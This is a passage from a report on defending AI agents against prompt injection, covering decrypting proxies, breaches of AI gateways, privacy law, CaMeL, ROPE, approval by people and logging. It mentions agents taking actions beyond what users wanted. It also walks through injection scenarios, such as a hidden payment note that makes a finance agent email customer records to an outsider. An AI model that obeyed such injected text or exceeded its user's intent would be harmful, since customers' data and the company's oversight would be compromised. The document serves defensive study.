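In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), Durumeric, Ma and colleagues measured how well proxies and antivirus programs did this job. Each browser opens a TLS connection by offering a characteristic list of encryption methods, and its web requests name the browser. If the list does not match the named browser, another program has probably intercepted the connection. The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections to Firefox's update servers, a group of shopping sites and Cloudflare's network.

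They then graded the encryption each intercepting program offered, from A (as good as a modern browser's) to F (so weak that an attacker on the route could decrypt the connection). They compared this grade with the one the browser would have received without interception.

| Connections | Share intercepted | Intercepted connections that became weaker | Intercepted connections left severely broken | Intercepted connections that became stronger |
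|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, all interception | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, network devices only | – | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

These figures are from the paper's detailed results. Its introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections for the three sites (97%, 32% and 54%). The row for network devices is the most relevant to companies, because much of the other interception came from antivirus programs on people's own computers. Interception sometimes helped people with outdated browsers, since the proxy offered better encryption than the browser could.

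Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve corporate products in early 2016. With default settings, eleven weakened the connection and five received an F. One of those five, Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway, did not check certificates at all. The only product with an A copied the browser's own choice of encryption methods, which shows that a proxy doesn't have to weaken the encryption. But none of the products performed the extra checks that many browsers had added, such as consulting the browser maker's list of withdrawn certificates.

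These results are too old to show how a current proxy performs. A new version of TLS removed many of the weak options in 2018, and vendors have had ten years to fix their products. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) reports an overwhelming consensus that interception significantly weakens connections, but it relies on earlier studies. Durumeric and colleagues recommend that companies check their own proxies, which they can do by using them to visit public test sites that deliberately present bad certificates.

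Researchers have also proposed changes to TLS that would let the browser check the second connection. In one proposal, every device along the route has its own certificate and passes the details of its encryption back to the browser. A company can't adopt such a change alone, because it alters the protocol. NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* describes ways to monitor encrypted traffic inside a company. Some of these avoid a proxy by sharing a server's keys with the monitoring system, but a company can't do that with an AI provider's servers.

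### US government guidance and a lost check

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory on TLS inspection in November 2019, and CISA encourages administrators to apply it (*NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*, 2019). The NSA accepts that inspection can be useful, but warns that a proxy may negotiate weaker encryption than the client and server would have chosen. It advises companies to decrypt the same traffic no more than once within their network. Many companies already use a proxy to decrypt web traffic and look for malware. Adding a second proxy behind it to decrypt and scan AI traffic would go against this advice, but they could add AI scanning to the existing proxy.

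Interception also removes the certificate check that the developer in the Alibaba Cloud case used to trace the injected text. Behind a decrypting proxy, his program would have received the proxy's certificate instead, and he would have had to rely on the proxy's checks and logs.

Microsoft says administrators must also turn off secure DNS for its client to route traffic by site name. Secure DNS encrypts the lookups that turn a site's name into an internet address. Without it, someone on the same public wireless network may be able to see which sites an employee's computer looks up.

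### The move to post-quantum encryption

Two computers that open a TLS connection first agree on a secret key through a key exchange. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the key from a recording of the older kinds of exchange. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist this. Many browsers and websites now use a hybrid exchange, which combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both.

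Encrypted traffic is at risk even before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the encryption, because an attacker can record the traffic now and decrypt it later. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that this warning was for operators of US national security systems, who face a deadline on 1 January. Officials said there was no immediate threat. An ordinary company has more time, but it may want to keep a merger plan or a patient's record secret for many years.

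A decrypting proxy takes part in two key exchanges, one with the browser and one with the AI service. If the browser and the service both support the hybrid method but the proxy does not, neither connection uses it, and the employee loses the post-quantum protection that a direct connection would have had.

Products differ widely in how they handle post-quantum key exchange when they decrypt traffic. Version 11.1 of Palo Alto Networks' firewall software prevents post-quantum and hybrid exchanges when it decrypts traffic, according to the company's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Detection and Control*. Gigamon's *About Inline TLS/SSL Decryption* describes a product that accepts a browser's offer of an early hybrid method but uses only the older half of it. Fortinet's firewall also used to downgrade such connections but now supports the hybrid method, according to the company's *Hybrid PQC support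 in proxy mode SSL deep inspection*.

Netskope offers one hybrid method in a test version that its support staff must turn on, and warns that the method uses more processing power. Skyhigh Security's cloud proxy has used hybrid exchanges by default since June 2025, according to the company's *Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC) for Secure Web Gateway Cloud*. Buyers should ask about both connections, because a proxy could support hybrid exchanges on only one of them.

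Government customers may also need certified encryption software. Microsoft says its Global Secure Access service has the US government's FedRAMP High accreditation for cloud services but is not yet certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for encryption modules.

### One system with everything readable

The finance agent's requests contain customer records, payment notes and emails. A coding agent's requests can include source code and any passwords it has read from configuration files. An attacker who controls the proxy can collect all this data as it passes, along with anything stored in the proxy's logs. Without the proxy, the attacker would have to break into the mailbox, the customer database and the code repository separately. The NSA's 2019 advisory makes the same point about inspection devices in general.

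The proxy also holds a signing key that company devices trust. A thief who copied it could create certificates for other websites, and the company's computers would accept them until the signing certificate expired or administrators withdrew it. Microsoft uses a short-lived certificate for routine signing, which limits how long a stolen key would be useful.

An attacker who controlled the proxy or gateway would not need to hide an injection in an email. A proxy or gateway can change the messages it forwards, so the attacker could add instructions to a tool output after the last scan, or alter a payment in the model's reply. TLS would not reveal the change, because it protects the connections on either side of the proxy or gateway separately.

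A gateway can still be safer than the alternative, which is often to store a provider key in every application. Suppose a company has 50 applications, each with its own key and a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. If the leaks are independent, the company has about a 40% chance of at least one leak a year, but most leaks would expose a single application. A gateway with the same 1% chance of a break-in would expose all 50 applications if it were breached. The expected number of exposed applications is 0.5 a year in both cases, so the gateway reduces the expected damage only if the company protects it better than an average application.

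### Break-ins at AI gateways

Microsoft (2026) published a detailed first-hand account of such a break-in in August. The target was a server running LiteLLM, widely used open-source gateway software, which its owner had left reachable from the internet. Microsoft believes the attackers got in through known flaws in the software. They then proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They copied the secrets in the gateway's running program, including keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and the password for its database.
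2. They installed software to mine cryptocurrency on the company's server, and removed mining software that other intruders might have left there.
3. They used the database password to copy the gateway's model settings and its "virtual keys", which it issues to applications so that they don't need the providers' real keys.
4. They set up ways to return later, including a login key of their own.

In a second case, attackers altered RAGFlow, a document-retrieval system, so that it captured each provider key as an administrator entered it. Microsoft advises companies to protect gateways as strictly as the systems that control access to everything else. It recommends keeping management pages off the internet, storing provider keys in a dedicated secret store, and giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, which caps the bill a thief can run up with a stolen team key.

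Attackers had also tampered with LiteLLM itself, uploading two malicious versions on 24 March 2026 to PyPI, the public library from which developers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Some agent frameworks include LiteLLM automatically, so a company could have installed one of these versions without choosing to. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image or its cloud service were not affected.

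The attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that the build system had downloaded a compromised copy of the scanner, which could read the passwords for publishing new releases because it ran in the same environment. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital, which issued a warning to British health organisations, puts the time at almost three hours. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without specifying an exact version to check their systems, which covers a longer period than either estimate.

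LiteLLM, a gateway that companies install partly to prevent prompt injection, had a separate flaw that allowed SQL injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for decades. When an application presented its key, the gateway pasted the key into a database query instead of sending it as a separate parameter, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*. An outsider without a valid key could therefore read the gateway's database and possibly change it. On 8 May 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to act.

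SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes an attack on another LiteLLM server, which had permission to use Amazon's hosted models. In May, Braintrust, which monitors AI applications for its customers, told them to replace their provider keys after hackers got into one of its Amazon accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

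These attackers mainly sought keys and free computing power, and the accounts do not describe the theft of stored conversations. None of the systems was a decrypting proxy, and most of the cases involve a single open-source product, so they are weak evidence of how often commercial proxies are compromised. But criminals already look for systems in this position, and an attacker interested in a particular company could use the same access to read its prompts.

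### Employee monitoring and the law

A proxy that scans for prompt injection also reads what employees write to AI services, which may include health questions or complaints about a manager. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for this and must tell employees about it. The company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and keep the data no longer than necessary. Consent is usually a weak basis at work because employees can't easily refuse. Companies tend to rely on their legitimate interest in security, which they must weigh against employees' interests.

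The EU's national data-protection authorities discussed TLS inspection in a June 2017 joint opinion on data processing at work. They accepted that a company has a legitimate interest in protecting its network, but considered it disproportionate to monitor everything employees do online. They advised companies to try less intrusive methods first. If inspection is strictly necessary, they said, the inspection device should avoid keeping a permanent log of employees' activity, for example by storing data only when it detects an incident. The opinion is not binding and was issued before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, but its principles have not changed.

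Other European rules also limit employee monitoring. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Romania had failed to protect an employee whose employer had read his personal messages on a work account. The court gave weight to whether the employer had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, a company with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

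US law gives employers more freedom. Federal law generally prohibits intercepting electronic communications but allows it if one of the parties consents, so employers usually have employees accept a monitoring policy. Some states add requirements. New York requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to notify new employees in writing and obtain their acknowledgement. A company with offices in Frankfurt and New York may therefore need different settings for each, even if both use the same proxy.

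Inspecting an unattended agent's traffic intrudes less on employees, because the agent writes no private messages. But the finance agent's requests contain many customers' names and payments. Those customers have rights over their data too, and a notice to employees doesn't inform them.

Companies often exempt banking and health websites from decryption to protect employees' privacy. Microsoft says its Explicit Forward Proxy, a preview feature for devices without Microsoft's client, requires decryption and ignores exemptions set by an administrator. A company that has promised employees not to decrypt certain sites would break that promise on devices that use this feature.

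### How long to keep logged prompts

Logs of agent traffic grow quickly because many applications send the full history with every request. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 5,000 tokens to its context. The task involves 100,000 tokens of text, but the requests add up to

$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 20) = 5{,}000 \times \frac{20 \times 21}{2} = 1{,}050{,}000$$

tokens. A log of complete requests would contain up to 20 copies of the same customer record. If the customer had a right to have the record deleted, the company would have to find all of them. Storing each text once, with a note of the requests that included it, would save space and make deletion easier.

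The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping such logs. A week might be enough to investigate a false alarm, but it could be far too short for an injection that enters an agent's memory and does harm weeks later, as in the attacks Chu describes. A reasonable compromise is to keep a basic record of times, tools and destinations for several months, and the full text for a much shorter time unless a detector has raised an alarm. The company would then lose the original text of any attack that no detector flagged, and it has to accept this or store more personal data.

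In the United States, stored prompts can also become evidence in a lawsuit. A company may then have to preserve and hand over logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

### Where the decryption takes place

A cloud proxy decrypts traffic in the vendor's data centre, which may be in another country. Microsoft warns US government customers that Global Secure Access may decrypt and process their data, including its content, outside the United States. This can happen when an employee travels, or when someone near a border connects to a data centre on the other side. Network delays and service availability can also affect the route. Microsoft does not offer the product in its clouds for the Department of Defense and for the most sensitive civilian work.

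European companies have a similar problem, since the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. An AI provider's agreement to process data only in Europe doesn't cover another vendor's proxy, so the company also needs to ask the proxy vendor where it decrypts data, runs the detector and stores logs.

### How much delay scanning adds

Published measurements of delay mostly cover the detector and not the whole proxy. Microsoft's setup instructions for Prompt Shield, for example, give no figure. Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 takes about 92 milliseconds for 512 tokens and its smaller version about 19, as noted earlier. These figures allow an estimate for the agent with 20 steps, if the scanner processes one window of 512 tokens at a time:

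| What the scanner reads | Tokens in the whole task | Prompt Guard 2 | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full request at every step | 1,050,000 | About 190 seconds | About 39 seconds |
| Only the text added at each step | 100,000 | About 18 seconds | About 4 seconds |

A scanner can process several windows at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. To scan only new text, a proxy has to recognise what it has already scanned. It could do this by storing a short fingerprint of each earlier text instead of the text itself. An agent's own software has an easier task, because it can scan each tool output once, when the tool returns it.

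An extra 18 seconds usually matters little when an unattended agent takes several minutes over a task, but an employee waiting for a chatbot would notice a delay of even a few seconds. Judges based on larger models take longer, so a company might reserve them for proposed payments and other consequential actions.

### What happens when the scanner fails

A company has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when the proxy or its detector fails. A "fail-open" system lets traffic through unscanned, while a "fail-closed" system blocks it, which leaves the company without AI services. A proxy or detector that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year.

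Brief failures also add up for agents. If one request in a thousand fails at random and an agent needs 20 requests for a task, about 2% of tasks encounter a failure. Most applications can try again. But if an agent has made a payment and not yet recorded it, restarting the task could repeat the payment. A company that blocks on failure should make sure its agents can resume tasks safely.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Prompt Shield blocks further requests once a customer reaches its rate limit. But if the client can't connect to the cloud service at all, a setting in the rule that matches the traffic determines whether the client blocks it or sends it directly to the internet. A company that scans its prompts every day could therefore still send them unscanned during an outage. Administrators should check this setting and test it by deliberately cutting off the service.

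Whether an agent should keep running when the scanner fails depends on what the agent can do. If it drafts replies that employees check, an hour without scanning adds little risk, and stopping it would frustrate its users. An agent that can pay suppliers should stop, because a delayed payment usually costs less than a fraudulent one. If a system fails open, meaning it lets traffic through unscanned, an attacker who can overload the scanner can also remove the protection.

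### What the proxy provides in return

Companies often have good reasons to decrypt traffic that have little to do with prompt injection. The best-established one is data-loss prevention, or stopping confidential information from leaving the company, such as customers' card numbers in a prompt to an unapproved chatbot. The proxy can also prevent some of the damage from an injection, for example by blocking a hijacked agent from sending those card numbers to a stranger's server.

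A proxy also helps a security team find out which AI services employees and software use. A company that doesn't know about an agent can't restrict its permissions or check its tools. The team can build much of this inventory without decrypting traffic, because site names and the amount of data sent are normally visible anyway. Decryption also lets the team see which account someone uses and whether they are sending sensitive material such as contracts.

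Gateways also provide an inventory, but only for the applications that use them. They can record each team's spending and let an administrator cut off a misbehaving agent by cancelling its virtual key. A gateway needs no substitute certificates and doesn't interfere with other websites, but it still concentrates the keys that attackers sought in 2026.

For prompt injection, the most relevant benefit of decrypting model traffic is a record for investigators. If an agent sends a file to a stranger, investigators need to find the text that caused it and any other agents that read the same text. The agent's own logs are usually better for this, because they can show which tool supplied each piece of text and include actions that never cross the network. But a developer may have forgotten to turn them on, and an attacker who takes over the agent's computer might delete them. A proxy's log is on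 a different system, so it is likely to survive, and it may be the only record if a product's vendor provides no logs.

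## What limits the damage when an injection is not detected?

Ordinary software can limit the damage by refusing actions that the user's task does not need, whatever the agent has read. In published tests, such restrictions cut the attack success rate to a few per cent or zero. The restrictions also stopped agents from finishing many legitimate tasks, and they do little to keep an attacker from falsifying what an agent writes.

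### One missed injection, two agents

Suppose the finance agent described earlier reads a payment note that tells it to email customer records to an outside address. The attacker has worded the note like ordinary business, so the detector passes it, and the model obeys. What happens next depends on the agent's access:

| Step | Agent with broad access | Agent with restricted access |
|---|---|---|
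| It looks up customers | It can open every customer record | It can open only unpaid invoices |
| It emails the outside address | The mail tool accepts any recipient | The mail tool accepts only the sales team's address and refuses the call |
| It finishes the task | The sales team gets a normal summary | The sales team gets a normal summary |
| The company finds out | Perhaps when a customer complains | The refused call can raise an alarm immediately |

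The restrictions follow from the employee's request, which named the payments, the invoices and the recipients before the agent read any notes. The note could still make the restricted agent match a payment to the wrong invoice or put a false figure in the summary. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) tested existing defences and found that restrictions resisted attacks that clearly crossed a boundary, but not those that corrupted a legitimate decision, because the resulting tool call looked valid.

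### Giving the agent only what the task needs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to which tools an agent can use, whether the current step needs a tool, what values each call contains, what data a tool returns and what authority the agent passes to a subagent. A company can set these limits by hand for an agent with one job, but a general assistant needs different limits for every request, so software has to determine them.

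*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested software that draws up a plan from the user's request alone and checks each proposed call against it. On AgentDojo, this reduced successful attacks by about 93%. Exempting tools that only read the user's own data did not reduce security, because the harmful step was nearly always a change or a message to an outside service. The test used an older agent that followed 45.7% of the attacks when undefended, so the paper limits its conclusion to agents that are similarly easy to hijack.

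A simpler method did almost as well. A model chose the tools for the task in advance, and the software switched off the rest. The attack success rate was 6.5%, with no loss of usefulness, but keeping that usefulness depends on tasks being fairly predictable, as they are in AgentDojo. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool filter on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents have to change their plans as they work. GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7%.

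Limiting an agent's tools also fails when the attacker wants the same kind of action as the user. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a fully hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work. In 14 of the cases its defence missed (78%), the attacker's action was the same type as the user's task. An agent that pays invoices needs a payment tool, so the software also has to check whom the agent pays.

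### Lowering privileges after the agent reads outside text

Permissions can also change during a task. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The simplest way to do this is to withdraw the tools for sending, paying and deleting as soon as untrusted text enters the context. This works for an agent that only answers questions about web pages, but the finance agent would lose its mail tool when it read the first payment note, and could not send the summary.

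Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that let an agent do more. Most of them settle the important decisions before the agent reads outside text, or give that text to a model that cannot act:

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Nothing through tool outputs, though a malicious request could affect the choice |
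| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
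| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and other models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once it has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

For example, an employee might ask an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to accounting. In the map-reduce design, an attacker who plants a malicious file can only get that file classified as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real invoice.

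### How CaMeL works

The best-known program-writing design is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It extends Willison's 2023 dual-LLM design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw in the earlier design that CaMeL corrects. In its example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planning model never reads the notes, but an injection in them can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the plan as written but sends the document to the attacker.

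In another of Willison's examples, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in these steps:

1. The planning model receives the request, but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
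2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. That model must return a value of a specified type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
5. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter runs a policy for the mail tool. If the recipient is not trusted, the software can refuse the call or ask the user.

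*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the policies as small Python functions. Each receives the proposed call, its inputs and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call.

Tags have to survive when the program combines data. If it computes a value *v* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the usual rule is

$$\text{sources}(v)=\bigcup_{i=1}^{n}\text{sources}(x_i),\qquad \text{readers}(v)=\bigcap_{i=1}^{n}\text{readers}(x_i)$$

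A value computed from several inputs keeps the sources of all of them, and only people who are allowed to read every input may read it. If Alice and Bob can both read one report but only Alice can read another, the mail policy can block an email to Bob that summarizes both.

### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a tool call to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The guarantee holds even if the injection goes undetected and fools the model that reads it. If the plan is only to read a calendar and send one email, a calendar entry cannot make the agent delete a file.

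An injection can still influence which branch a program takes. If the plan pays an invoice when the reading model marks the goods as delivered, a false delivery note can cause a payment. An injection can also change the wording of a summary. The policies limit where data goes but do not check whether it is true, and they cover only actions that somebody has written a policy for.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a known weakness in which a value can keep a trusted label even though untrusted data determined how the program set it. Another weakness is that retries after a refused action can reveal information through the pattern of refusals.

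Several agents that each use CaMeL can still be unsafe together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent queried a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. The coordinator's instructions to the messaging agent included a summary from the database that contained an injection. The messaging agent treated all of its instructions as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately and keeping the tags on the data.

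### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's tasks among several agents and tested five models. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent used it, and to zero with the separate data channel. One of the researchers had helped to design CaMeL, but rival groups also found that it blocked the attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a re-run on the original AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded.

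Most of the improvement in the average came from older models. CaMeL reduced the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, the rate for Claude Fable 5 was already only 1.5%, and no attack worked on GPT-5.5. These attacks are too weak to measure how much CaMeL helps the newer models. For them, its main advantage is a guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has collected yet.

CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful. In SecureClaw's re-run, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Better models write better plans, so this loss may keep shrinking.

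### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL has the most trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. An employee might ask an agent to follow the instructions in John's email, and no model can plan those steps without reading the email. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email assistant's choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. In many routine tasks, it does not. For other tasks, the planning model can try to write a program that covers everything the agent might find, but such programs become long. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical interface. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

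Another solution lets the agent react to data but not loosen its policy. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the agent write programs in a language that rejects any program that breaks the policy. The agent can read a result and then write another program under the same policy or a stricter one. In the paper's example, an agent compiling a bibliography can add only entries from a trusted database. An injection might still influence which entries the agent picks, but it cannot make the agent add an invented one. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL.

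### ROPE, a more flexible successor

Ma and colleagues' system, ROPE, also does not fix the order of the agent's steps. It checks the sensitive values in each call, such as a payment's recipient. Before the task starts, a model reads only the user's request and trusted account information, and sets a rule for where each value may come from. A recipient might have to appear in the request, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's own protected records. When the agent proposes a call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary software checks whether the value appears in a source the rule accepts.

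ROPE relies on the email system to verify the sender and ignores any claim about origin in the message itself, so writing "from Alice" in an email does not make it count as hers. This avoids the weakness of the detector rule described earlier, which trusts any instruction in "an email from Alice".

The table shows results on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT is an earlier defence that predicts the agent's steps from the request.

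| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across the four models, agents with ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as undefended agents, and at most 0.3% of attacks succeeded. On AgentDojo, 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks succeeded, and a program that kept rewording its injections raised that rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. None of the four models is recent, so the completion rates probably understate what current agents could do.

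Ma and colleagues examined all 51 attacks that succeeded in their standard tests. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had let a source that the attacker could write to supply a sensitive value.

ROPE also refused a legitimate payment. A user asked the agent to collect an electricity bill and pay it, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and ROPE could not verify who had written the bill. The refusal is inconvenient, but an agent that pays any account number it finds in a document would be easy to defraud. A person could compare the number with an earlier bill.

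### Who writes the policies?

Somebody has to decide which tools are dangerous, which sources count as trusted and who may read what. Willison has worked in application security for two decades and still has trouble with Amazon's permission rules, so he is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to write policies. The policies also need updating whenever a company adds a tool.

A model can do much of the work of writing and adjusting these rules. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted a table of sensitive values and default rules from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it once. The same model then adjusted the rules for each request, loosening only two across 60 tasks. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. When the researchers prohibited loosening, no attacks succeeded with any of the models, but the cheaper ones completed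 at most 18.3% of harmless tasks.

CaMeL's policies are also limited because they check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent must resolve or escalate a security incident before it finishes, which is hard to express as a check on a single call. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and can send a faulty plan back to the model for repair.

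### Limiting where data can go

Limiting outgoing data removes one of the three conditions Willison says an attacker needs to steal it. A company can restrict the recipients its mail tool accepts, block network connections the task does not need and stop its applications from loading images from unknown addresses. It can enforce these limits outside the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes doing this in the core of an operating system, which blocks any function call the agent has no permission to make.

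A list of approved destinations is often too coarse. The coding agents described earlier could leak credentials through GitHub, which they needed for their work. A narrower permission would let the agent write to one private project but not post public comments. CaMeL's tags can be more precise still, since they can allow the same mail tool to send a customer a price list but not a salary file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore presents these checks as an addition to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which systems an agent can reach.

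Even an approved recipient can be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if an employee asks an agent to reply to an attacker's email, an injection could hide confidential data in the reply as invisible characters. Software can remove such characters, but it cannot easily recognise a secret in ordinary prose. Shorter and more rigid outputs are safer because they can carry less information. A field that accepts only yes or no carries one bit, while a free-text field can hold an entire customer record.

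Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything requiring access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

### Asking a person to approve

A person who reviews an agent's actions can catch one that is technically permitted but obviously wrong, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account. But Anthropic says that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. It found that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests, though most of those actions were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness.

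Careful reviewers can also miss things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a person approving an email cannot see a message hidden in it, and that many computer commands mean little to a non-expert. It helps to ask for approval rarely and to show the relevant evidence. A request might show that the agent wants to pay £8,000 to an account the company has never used, and that the account number came from an email attachment. A system that tracks where data came from can add the source automatically.

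Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these requests with a judge model. In Anthropic's tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. When the judge blocks an action, the agent can look for a safer method. A person takes over after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

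### What scanning adds to restrictions

Scanning is most useful for harms that restrictions don't prevent. In 44 of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE, the harm was in text that the agent was allowed to send or show. A scanner that checks outgoing links might have caught some of the phishing messages. Scanning can also protect purchased software whose permissions the company cannot change.

Detection and restrictions together can stop more attacks than either alone. Suppose 1,000 injections would succeed against an unprotected agent, a detector catches 80% of them, and restrictions stop 93%. If the two methods fail independently, 14 attacks succeed. But both may miss the same attacks, such as an injection that asks for a plausible payment in ordinary business language. In the worst case, the detector misses all 70 attacks that get past the restrictions, and all 70 succeed.

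Willison reports that Trajectory Labs tested auto mode for Anthropic in July 2026, and that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Auto mode checks both incoming text and actions. Willison would love to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for its coding agent, but he had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and a specially trained attacker did much better in the September coding tests described earlier, even with Anthropic's probes on.

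Restrictions also reduce the harm from a detector's mistakes. If a missed injection can do little damage, the company can reasonably use the milder responses to alarms described earlier. A refused tool call may also be a better alarm than a detector's score, because an agent doesn't need to email a stranger to match invoices.

### What logs add after an incident

When the restricted finance agent's email is refused, investigators can search the logs for the payment note and for other notes from the same payer. They can then replace any exposed passwords and delete whatever the agent saved to its memory after reading the note.

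A log of model traffic shows what was in the context, but not which part caused the action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) stresses that a text can lead to unsafe behaviour in ways that may not be clear from its content alone. A system like CaMeL can record that the recipient's address came from the payment note. Without such a record, investigators can rerun the logged request with and without the note, much as AgentSentry does during a task. They need the complete request and the same model version, and should repeat the test several times because the model's output varies.

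Logs also help a company work out whose data the attacker may have obtained. The broad agent could open any customer record, so investigators need a complete log to rule out the records it never opened. The restricted agent could open only unpaid invoices, so investigators have far fewer records to consider, even if part of the log is missing.
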